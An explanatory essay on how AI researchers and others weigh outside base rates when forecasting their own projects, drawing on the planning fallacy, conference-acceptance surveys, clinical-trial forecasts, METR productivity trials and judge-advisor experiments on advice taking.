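# Why AI researchers discount outsiders' base rates about their own projects

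## What an outside base rate is and how its use is measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often forecast their own work, estimating when an experiment will finish, whether a conference will accept a paper and whether a line of research will succeed. Other people can forecast the same projects mainly from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases.

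Researchers who hear a base rate tend to adjust their own estimates only a little. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of authors at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Their median forecast for their own papers was still a 70% chance of acceptance, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Psychologists had described the same pattern decades earlier in fields far from AI, and most of the terms for discussing it come from them.

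### The curriculum project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalled asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

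He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. Among those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox ranked it a little below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the book.

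*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) contains an earlier version of the story, which a user of the discussion forum LessWrong copied into the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. Its figures match those in the later version: estimates of 18 to 30 months, 40% of teams giving up, seven to ten years for the rest, and completion about eight years later. The only difference is that the 1993 text rounds the 40% up to "an even chance of failure".

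The story is weak evidence because Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman himself called the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke. Fox's own written estimate is more instructive. He put down roughly two years, like everyone else, although he already knew how the other teams had done. He had not connected that knowledge with his own project until Kahneman prompted him.

### Reference classes and the two views

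The teams Fox had in mind are a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to get a base rate. His 40% is the base rate of failure in that class. For a forecast of how long a project will take, the equivalent is how long those cases usually took, here seven to ten years.

The team's first answer was an inside view, a forecast built from the plan and details of the case. They extrapolated from the number of chapters they meant to write and the time the first two had taken. An outside view is a forecast built from what happened in a reference class of similar cases, and making one requires very little knowledge of the chapters.

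The idea is older than the two labels. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described an "internal" and an "external" approach and explained why the internal one tends to underestimate how long a project will take. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is about 65%. A planner who considers each hazard separately will dismiss each one as unlikely. Past completion times already include such delays, whether or not anyone can name them.

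Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the error of expecting one's own task to finish sooner than similar past tasks did. They wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for it, even those with long experience of missing their own deadlines.

Taking the outside view still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the reference class. For the sales of a new book, Kahneman and Tversky considered other books by the same author, books on the same topic and books of the same general type. A broad class provides plenty of data, but its cases may have little in common with the new one. With a narrow class the match is closer, though the new case may fall outside the range of past ones. A researcher planning a study has the same problem, since her own past studies resemble it most but there may be only four of them.

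Kahneman and Tversky also suggested using a different quantity when a project seems too novel to compare with others. The costs of two development projects in different technologies may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they went over budget can be compared. The same should be true of months of delay.

### How far people move towards an outside estimate

Kahneman's team never wrote down a second estimate, so we don't know exactly how much Fox's figures changed their views. Psychologists measure such changes with judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then revise their own.

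Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a simple version with 30 undergraduates. Each student first estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw the same questions again, with their own first answer shown beside that of an "advisor", which the computer had drawn at random from 50 estimates by earlier students. They then gave a final answer to each question and earned a small cash bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In Yaniv's sample trial, the student had said 1905 and the advisor 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so a student who averaged the two dates would have missed by less than two years.

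The measure that comes out of this is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a researcher expects a result in 6 months. An outsider tells her that similar projects took 18 months, and she revises her estimate to 9. She has moved 3 months out of a possible 12, so the weight she gave the base rate is 3/12, or 0.25. The weight would have been 0 if she had ignored the base rate, 0.5 if she had said 12 months, and 1 if she had adopted the base rate outright. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) rearranges the formula to show that the final estimate is a weighted average of the other two, which in this example is 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 6 = 9. Yaniv's students averaged a weight of 0.27, close to the researcher's 0.25.

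The measure makes sense only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, which it did more than 95% of the time in Yaniv's data. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI recommendations in pathology, notes. Averages can also hide differences between people. Himmelstein and Budescu found that people's weights cluster around declining the advice, adopting it whole and compromising. If three researchers ignore a base rate and a fourth adopts it, their mean weight is 0.25, the same as if all four had moved a quarter of the way toward it. A manager trying to get a team to use base rates would want to know which of these had happened.

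Giving a base rate little weight is not necessarily a mistake. Egocentric discounting means giving another person's estimate less weight than its accuracy deserves, so identifying it requires knowing the right weight. For two independent, equally accurate estimates, the right weight is usually taken to be 0.5, which suits a student hearing another student's guess. But a base rate summarises many cases, and the researcher may see ways in which their own project differs from them, so the right weight could be above or below 0.5.

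Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to find how much weight the base rate should get. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. When judging which of two manuscripts will sell more, the publisher would be right 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough index of how well the publisher's impressions predict sales. The publisher should keep only that fraction of the distance from the average, which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies and a weight of advice of 0.4 on the base rate. A publisher who could rank manuscripts no better than chance should put a weight of 1 on the base rate and forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically. It depends on the publisher honestly estimating how often they would be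 right about pairs.

### Scoring the forecasts afterwards

Once outcomes are known, a scoring rule can show whose forecasts were better. The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A researcher who gives her project a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

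The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) gave an example of ten occasions, with rain on three of them. He showed that a forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by forecasting the base rate, 30%, every time. Those forecasts score 0.42 on his original scale, which adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, and 0.21 on today's scale, which counts only the squared error for rain.

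Constant forecasts of this sort do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the projects a forecaster rates at 30% succeed. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the cases that succeed. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a standard way of splitting the Brier score into the uncertainty in the questions themselves, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination.

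Suppose three of ten research projects succeed, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An outsider who knows only the base rate gives every project a 30% chance. A researcher sorts them into five promising projects, which she rates at 90%, and five weaker ones, which she rates at 30%. All three successes are in the promising group, so 60% of the projects in that group succeed and none in the other group do.

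| Forecaster | Promising five | Other five | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Researcher | 90% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Researcher, each forecast cut by 30 points | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The researcher knows much more than the outsider, but they tie on the overall score because her forecasts are all 30 points too optimistic. The last row corrects her forecasts with hindsight, so nobody could have made exactly that correction beforehand. It shows what she could gain by using the base rate to set the general level of her forecasts while keeping her own ranking of the projects.

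### Outsiders, projects and the field

An outsider here is a person, crowd or statistical model that forecasts a project without working on it. Examples include a colleague at the next desk, a formula fitted to past grant applications, and a superforecaster, who is a generalist with a top record in past forecasting tournaments. Fox was an insider because he was on the team, even though he supplied an outside view. Outsiders can also take an inside view, for instance when a reviewer reads a research plan, finds it convincing and forecasts from its details. Advice can therefore fail because of who is forecasting or because of what the forecast is based on.

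It also matters whether a forecast is about a project or the field. A project forecast concerns one's own study, paper or agenda, such as whether it will succeed or when it will be finished. A field forecast concerns AI as a whole, such as a benchmark score or the arrival of a capability, and here an outsider is someone who does not work in AI. Good reference classes are much easier to find for projects, because conferences publish acceptance rates and labs can look up how long their past studies took. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as when there will be an effective cure for leukemia, are essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases. Many questions about future AI capabilities look more like the leukemia question.

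NeurIPS authors would have forecast far better on their own projects by repeating the figure they were shown. On the field as a whole, outsiders have often expected less progress than AI then made, so a researcher who dismissed their forecasts might have been right to. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts in 2022 were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions ranged from bioweapons and renewable energy to AI benchmarks, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so the overall tie is weak evidence about AI alone.

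## How well researchers forecast their own projects

Forecasts about projects are easier to check than forecasts about a whole field, because many researchers can answer the same question about their own work and learn the outcome within months or a few years. Conference submissions are convenient to study because thousands of authors wait for the same kind of decision at the same time.

### Paper acceptance at NeurIPS

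NeurIPS received 9,034 papers from 23,882 authors in 2021. Rastogi and colleagues opened their survey four days after the submission deadline and asked authors to estimate the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The question included the 21% base rate for acceptance.

Authors gave 9,907 forecasts of their papers' chances of acceptance. The forecasts averaged 67.7%, with a median of 70%, but the acceptance rate was 25.8%. More than 5% of the forecasts were 100%, and fewer than 15% were below 40%.

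Few authors gave their papers a 35% chance of acceptance or less, and the conference accepted those papers about as often as their authors expected. Above 35%, the forecasts had no relation to the outcome, so an author who said 90% was no more likely to have a paper accepted than one who said 50%.

The Brier scores were correspondingly poor. Male authors averaged 0.40 and female authors 0.44. Authors invited to review for the conference scored 0.36, and the more senior researchers invited to oversee the reviewing scored 0.33, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the conference accepts a quarter of papers, forecasting 25% for every paper scores 0.1875. Forecasting 50% for every paper scores 0.25, which is still better than the senior researchers did.

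An author who repeated the 21% given in the question would have scored about 0.19. Someone who gave every paper 67.7%, the authors' average forecast, would have scored about 0.37. Rastogi and colleagues adjusted the group scores for seniority, region and gender, so the comparison is rough, but male and female authors both scored worse than 0.37. Their forecasts were too high on average, and varying them from paper to paper seems to have made them even less accurate.

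Authors answered for only 26.7% of the possible author-paper pairs. The missing answers could have been different, although 27% of the forecasts were for papers the conference later accepted, which is close to the overall acceptance rate. The researchers describe no reward for accuracy. They also point out that authors may have exaggerated if they feared that a reviewer or co-author would see their answers, even though the survey promised that neither would.

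The survey cannot show how much the 21% figure changed authors' forecasts. Every author saw it and gave a single forecast, so there is no first estimate to put into the formula for the weight of advice. We can still calculate an upper limit. An author who ended at 70% can't have started above 100%, so she moved at most 30 of the 79 points between 100% and 21%, a weight of 0.38. At least half of the forecasts were 70% or higher, and this limit applies to all of them. The true weights were probably well below 0.38, since few authors are likely to have started out certain of success. Many must also have known the conference's rough acceptance rate already, and if they had taken it into account, seeing the figure would not have changed their forecasts.

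### Ranking papers against each other

Some of the authors' error came from the unpredictability of peer review. In a separate experiment that year, the organisers sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. No one could predict these decisions very accurately, but that is a reason to forecast close to the base rate, and it cannot explain why the average forecast was more than 40 points above it.

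Authors did know something about which of their papers were better. Those with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time, so 66% may be close to the best anyone could do. Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule for pairs, a forecaster with that record would move only about a third of the way from the base rate to their own estimate.

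In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which is of similar standing to NeurIPS. The rankings covered 2,592 submissions. The conference accepted about 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest.

The researchers also asked authors how likely reviewers were to give their lowest-ranked paper an average score equal to or higher than their top paper's. Authors put the chance at 36.6% on average, and it happened to 42.2% of them. They were overconfident by about 6 points, whereas the NeurIPS authors had overestimated their chances by about 42 points.

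The two surveys asked different questions at different conferences, so the comparison is only suggestive. One likely reason for the gap is that an author can be optimistic about every paper she rates separately, but when she compares two papers, she cannot expect each to beat the other. A lab may get more useful forecasts by asking its researchers which of two projects is more likely to work than by asking how likely each one is to work.

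Authors' rankings also predicted how often other researchers would cite the papers. *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2026) followed the ICML papers for 16 months. Papers at the top of their authors' rankings averaged 20 citations, twice as many as papers at the bottom. Seventeen of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations had been ranked first by at least one author.

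The rankings predicted better than the reviewers' scores, but by less than the averages imply. When the researchers used each to pick promising papers from held-out data, 31.8% of the picks based on rankings were correct, against 30.7% of those based on review scores. Authors may also work harder to publicise the papers they like best, which would bring in citations even if they had no foresight. Even so, a conference-wide acceptance rate is the same for every paper, so it cannot help anyone choose between two of them.

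### Clinical trials

Researchers might want to forecast outcomes other than acceptance. In medicine, we can check several such forecasts because investigators enter their planned sample size and finishing date in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, before they recruit any patients.

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials and received forecasts from 740. Each investigator estimated how likely their own trial was to reach statistical significance on its main outcome, to recruit as many patients as planned, and to close by the date in the register. By 2019, Benjamin and colleagues knew the main outcome of 104 trials, the recruitment of 281, and whether 536 had closed on time.

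| Outcome | Trials | Mean forecast | Actual rate | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score using the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result on main outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closed on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the score of an outsider who always forecasts the base rate. Benjamin and colleagues used base rates of 48.3% for a significant result, 54.0% for full recruitment and 27.3% for closing on time. The base rate for closing on time was double the rate among the investigators' own trials, but it still gave far better forecasts than the investigators did. The comparison slightly favours the outsider, because the recruitment and timing rates come from more than 7,000 trials that other investigators had registered in the same years, and nobody could have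 known those results in advance.

The investigators' forecasts were worst on timing, which is consistent with the planning fallacy. For a third of the trials, they put the chance of closing on time at 90% or more. More than half of their recruitment forecasts were also 90% or above, but fewer than half of the trials recruited fully.

On the main outcome, the investigators tied with the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.25. Like the researcher in the earlier worked example, they knew more than this score reflects. In a random pair of trials, one that reached significance and one that did not, the investigator in charge of the successful trial would have given the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Miscalibration added 0.064 to the investigators' score. With that error corrected in hindsight, their forecasts would have scored about 0.19 and beaten the base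 rate.

The investigators knew much less about logistics. The same comparison gives 64% for recruitment and 55% for closing on time, barely better than chance. With the miscalibration removed, their timing forecasts would have scored about 0.11, almost the same as if they had given every trial a 13.4% chance of closing on time, the share that did. A scientist who hears that studies like hers usually run late therefore has little reason to keep her own date, but may have some reason to trust her own judgment about whether the idea will work.

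Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, although they and their trials mostly resembled a random sample of those who didn't. The researchers who surveyed them paid nothing for accurate answers. At least 94% of the forecasts for each outcome were multiples of five, so the investigators may have given the questions little thought. Some may have wanted to appear more confident about their own trial than they were. Forecasts were somewhat more accurate for the 104 trials with all three outcomes known, so trials that report their results promptly may also run more smoothly.

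Working on a trial may not make people more optimistic about it. In an earlier study that Benjamin and colleagues mention, neurologists who were co-investigators on a trial were no more hopeful about the treatment than independent experts. Benjamin and colleagues did not ask any outside experts for forecasts, so their study shows that investigators do worse than a statistical benchmark, but not that they do worse than other people.

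### Developers and AI tools

A study of programmers did ask outside experts for forecasts, and theirs were further off than the programmers' own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before starting each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI.

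The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but the researchers found that it increased the time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The researchers also described the study in detail to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. The economics experts expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts by 38%.

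Being paid and not being part of the project did not make the experts more realistic. A base rate from earlier research would not have helped them either. Earlier experiments on coding tasks had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster, and workplace studies had found that it raised output by 14% to 51%. But the experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very simple web server, and the workplace studies counted things like lines of code, which can increase without anyone getting more done. Expert developers working on large projects they knew well were a poor match for that reference class.

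As in the other studies, the insiders were better at comparing cases than at judging the general level. The correlation between forecast and actual task times was 0.64 when the developers could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They could tell which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up their work.

After the study, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If people can misremember the effect of a tool they have just used for months, written start and finish dates are a safer basis for a reference class than a team's memories of past projects.

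The measured slowdown soon went out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

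METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. The developers' forecast of a 24% time saving was badly wrong in the spring of 2025, but a similar forecast could have been about right a year later.

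METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving every participant the same one, making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Each person was randomly assigned one of two AI models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so its result can't be compared directly with the 2025 trial, but it does suggest that the benefit of AI tools can change a great deal from one model to the next. A researcher would be right to discount an outsider who still relied on the 19% slowdown.

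### The missing experiment on AI researchers

No published judge-advisor experiment appears to have given AI researchers an outsider's base rate for their own projects and measured how far their forecasts moved towards it. The NeurIPS survey comes closest in subject, but its respondents answered only once. Nobody showed the clinical investigators or the METR developers a base rate before they made their forecasts.

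Weak evidence suggests that knowing a base rate lowers people's estimates of their own performance. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how much AI had increased the value of their work. Median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff lowered their figures because they remembered the developers' overestimates in the 2025 trial.

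The survey can't show whether that explanation is correct. METR's staff may do different work from the other respondents, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. They may also have lowered their estimates too much, since the trial they remembered used tools from a year earlier. Nobody measured any respondent's actual gains, so the staff's lower answers were not necessarily more accurate.

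Researchers have also begun to test how well AI systems forecast the results of their own research. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and estimated the probability of outcomes they had registered in advance. An outside reader, also an AI model, forecast the same outcomes from the registrations and the paper the work started from. The agents' Brier score was 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such outcomes occurred in other projects. The agents' extra reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over the outside reader, and the average forecast of six such readers scored 0.179, better than the agents.

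Unlike the NeurIPS authors, the agents beat the base rate and did not all lean towards optimism. Some models gave probabilities that were too high and others too low. The results also show that an outsider who reads a research plan can forecast much better than one who only knows the base rate. But the study compared separate forecasts, so it does not measure how much an agent would change its forecast if it saw the reader's estimate.

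## How much weight people give to other people's estimates

Psychologists have run more than a hundred judge-advisor experiments on other topics. The results show roughly how far people shift their estimates towards someone else's and what makes them shift more or less.

### The average weight

In 2022, researchers pooled 129 data sets from these experiments, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. How far they moved depended mainly on what the experimenters told them about the advisor. They moved 48% of the way towards advisors who sounded good, such as experts, 37% towards neutral ones, such as "another participant", and 32% towards ones who sounded poor. People treated an unknown advisor more like a bad one than a good one, which is a disadvantage for anyone who quotes a base rate without saying where it came from.

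Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference to how much weight people gave other people's estimates, and neither did paying them for accuracy, once the researchers accounted for how the advisor was described.

The type of question did matter. When the advisor was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on questions that were uncertain or a matter of opinion, such as future share prices or ratings of a service. Project forecasts are uncertain too, but researchers may not take more advice on them. The second group of questions mixes forecasts with ratings that have no right answer, and researchers may not feel uncertain, judging by the NeurIPS authors' confidence.

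The true averages are probably somewhat lower than these. The pattern of published results suggests that some studies that found low weights went unpublished, and experimenters usually record a move away from the advice as zero weight.

Yaniv estimated how much accuracy his students lost by discounting advice. He used the correct answers to calculate the best weight to give the advice on each question. These weights averaged 0.44, compared with the 0.27 the students gave. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to the weight on every question would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

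The loss was small because the students and their advisors were about equally accurate. If two estimates are independent and equally good, moving 27% of the way from one to the other achieves nearly four-fifths of the reduction in average squared error that moving halfway would. Discounting advice reduces accuracy much more when the advice is far better than the first estimate. A NeurIPS author who started at 70% and gave the 21% acceptance rate a weight of 0.27 would end at 57%, still more than double that rate.

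### Declining, adopting and compromising

Few people move 39% of the way toward the advice. In 58% of Yaniv's 450 trials, the student gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less, and in 22% the weight was about 0.7 or more. Only 20% of the weights were close to 0.5.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies with a model that splits each revision into two steps. In the first, a person declines the advice, adopts it outright or decides to compromise. In the second, those who compromise choose how far to move. Overall, people compromised most often and seldom adopted advice outright. Their choices varied a great deal between individuals and studies, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

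The mix of these responses affects accuracy even when the average weight stays the same. Suppose everyone's first estimate and the advice are independent and equally accurate. If everyone in a group moves 30% of the way toward the advice, the group's average squared error falls by 42%. If 40% of the group ignore the advice and the rest move halfway, the average weight is still 0.3, but the error falls by only 30% because the people who ignored the advice did not become more accurate.

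People often refuse to revise their first estimate even when it is almost certainly wrong. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students two, four or eight other people's estimates of when historical events took place. The students kept their first answer in 38% to 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of those first answers were correct.

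Someone who doesn't adjust their estimate at all may think the reference class is irrelevant, whereas someone who moves a third of the way toward the outsider's estimate has probably accepted the reference class but trusts their own plan more.

### Advice based on many cases

A base rate built from 200 past projects should usually count for more than one colleague's guess, but people do not seem to give much extra weight to larger numbers of cases or opinions. Yaniv (2012) noted that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Yaniv and Milyavsky's students cut their average error by 27% with two opinions, 28% with four and 33% with eight, but would have done better by taking the median of all the answers, including their own.

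Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this more directly by giving 671 people a guessing task. Some participants received an estimate from one person, chosen at random from 314 who had taken part earlier. Others received an estimate from an algorithm, which they knew drew on all 314. Participants gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm a weight of 0.34. The right weight was about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm, since a participant's own guess only added one more to the 314. Participants therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the single person, but underweighted it by much more.

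The word "algorithm" may also have helped. In three earlier experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice, an average of many people's estimates, but attributed it either to other people or to an algorithm. Both descriptions were true because an algorithm had processed the estimates. In a fourth experiment, university participants again guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice came either from "another participant" or from an algorithm.

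| Task | People | Weight when the advice came from people | Weight when it came from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing the man's weight, university participants | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

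Another 52 university participants could choose their advisor, and 39 of them chose the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the results of the attraction experiment, which was in their own field. Accurate predictions improved their chance of winning $100. The academics expected participants to give the algorithm's estimates 14 points less weight than other people's estimates, but participants had given them about 11 points more.

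People were less likely to choose a statistical model's estimate when the alternative was their own. In a further experiment, 403 people had to estimate where a US state ranked for airline passengers. Before seeing the data, they chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

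Two-thirds is still a majority, so people do not reject statistics on principle. But Logg and colleagues describe work by Dietvorst and others in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. Base rates are constantly and visibly wrong about individual cases. A 21% acceptance rate, for example, doesn't describe any single paper, because each one is either accepted or rejected. Researchers who have watched a few projects succeed despite a low base rate may therefore trust base rates less than Logg and colleagues' participants trusted an algorithm with no track record.

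### Advice that is far from one's own estimate

A researcher who plans to finish in 6 months may hear that similar projects took 18, three times her own estimate. Yaniv tested the effect of distance by showing 48 students real answers from earlier participants that were near their own, further away or very far away, with average gaps of 24, 50 and 94 years. Students whose first answers had been relatively accurate gave this advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, respectively. The less accurate students gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline. In a follow-up with computer-generated advice at fixed distances, the weight fell with distance in both groups.

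Yaniv argues that people adjust their estimates slightly when an advisor disagrees with them slightly, but take a large disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a serious mistake. People who know the subject tend to attribute that mistake to the advisor.

When people receive several opinions, they often seem to leave out the distant ones. Yaniv and Milyavsky compared their students' final answers with the answers that various simple rules would have produced. With four or eight opinions, the best match was a rule they called egocentric trimming, which discards the one or two opinions furthest from the student's own and averages the rest. Ignoring outliers can be sensible, but the students would have been more accurate if they had dropped the opinions furthest from the group as a whole instead of those furthest from their own.

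Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found a more complicated pattern. In six experiments, students estimated the distances between European capitals, the calories in food or the dates of events in German history. A computer then gave them advice at many distances from each first estimate, in some experiments up to 150% above it.

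Students mostly ignored advice that was very close to their own estimate. In the first experiment, they ignored it about 80% of the time when the gap was smallest, but they became more confident in their answer. They gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance from their estimate, and the weight declined slowly beyond that. More distant advice still moved their estimates further.

Suppose a researcher expects a project to take 6 months and would give a weight of 0.4 to an outside estimate of 9 months but only 0.3 to one of 18. The 9-month estimate would move her to 7.2 months and the 18-month estimate to 9.6. An outsider who lowered the 18-month estimate to make it more believable would therefore change her estimate less. But 18 months is 200% above her plan, beyond the range Schultze and colleagues tested, and other evidence conflicts. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that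 reviews this research, reports that Hütter and Ache (2016) found that people gave distant advice more weight than near advice, while Moussaïd and colleagues (2013) found that people generally ignored distant advice.

Researchers are probably more likely to trim a base rate when they see it alongside other estimates. A researcher might ask three colleagues, hear 5, 7 and 8 months, and then find that past projects took 18, which makes the base rate the outlier. Kahneman's curriculum team was in this position when Fox's figures clashed with everyone's private estimates. If the team behaved like Schultze and colleagues' students, their agreement with one another would also have made them more confident, even though it was poor evidence because they were all looking at the same plan.

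### Why people favour their own estimates

People can combine other people's opinions reasonably well, but they discount those opinions when combining them with their own. Psychologists have several explanations for this.

Yaniv's explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for someone else's. He and Kleinberger proposed this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). If they are right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their first answer. In Yaniv's first experiment in 2004, the more accurate half of the students did discount it more, giving it a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

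In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation by asking 99 people online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each of their answers next to another person's and could revise their own. For one country, the researchers secretly presented the participant's real answer as the other person's and an invented number as the participant's own. Seventy-six people said they had not noticed.

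If the reasons behind an answer determine its weight, those 76 people should have moved most of the way to the "advice", since it was the answer they had reasons for. They moved 39% of the way, more than the 23% they moved on the ordinary questions, but they still favoured the number they wrongly believed was theirs. Trouche and colleagues suspected that the real answer had gained some weight because it was familiar. In a second experiment they made both numbers familiar by using the participant's own answer for a different country as the false one, and participants moved 26% of the way.

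People might also invent reasons for whatever number they believe is theirs. To test this, the researchers told another group to answer as quickly as possible, which should have left them less time to invent reasons. This group discounted other people's estimates just as much. But they answered only slightly faster, in 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3, so the test was weak.

These results show that people favour a number simply because they think it is theirs. They don't show that reasons are irrelevant, because someone who spends a few seconds guessing life expectancy in Brazil has few reasons to draw on, while a researcher may have spent weeks on a plan. *Context of advice* describes another experiment, in which people gave advice more weight after thinking of reasons it might be right, and less after thinking of reasons it might be wrong.

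A base rate also differs from ordinary advice because the reasons for it are easy to see. An outsider can show a researcher the list of past projects and how long each one took. If she reads the list and still keeps her estimated completion date, it isn't because she lacked access to the outsider's reasons.

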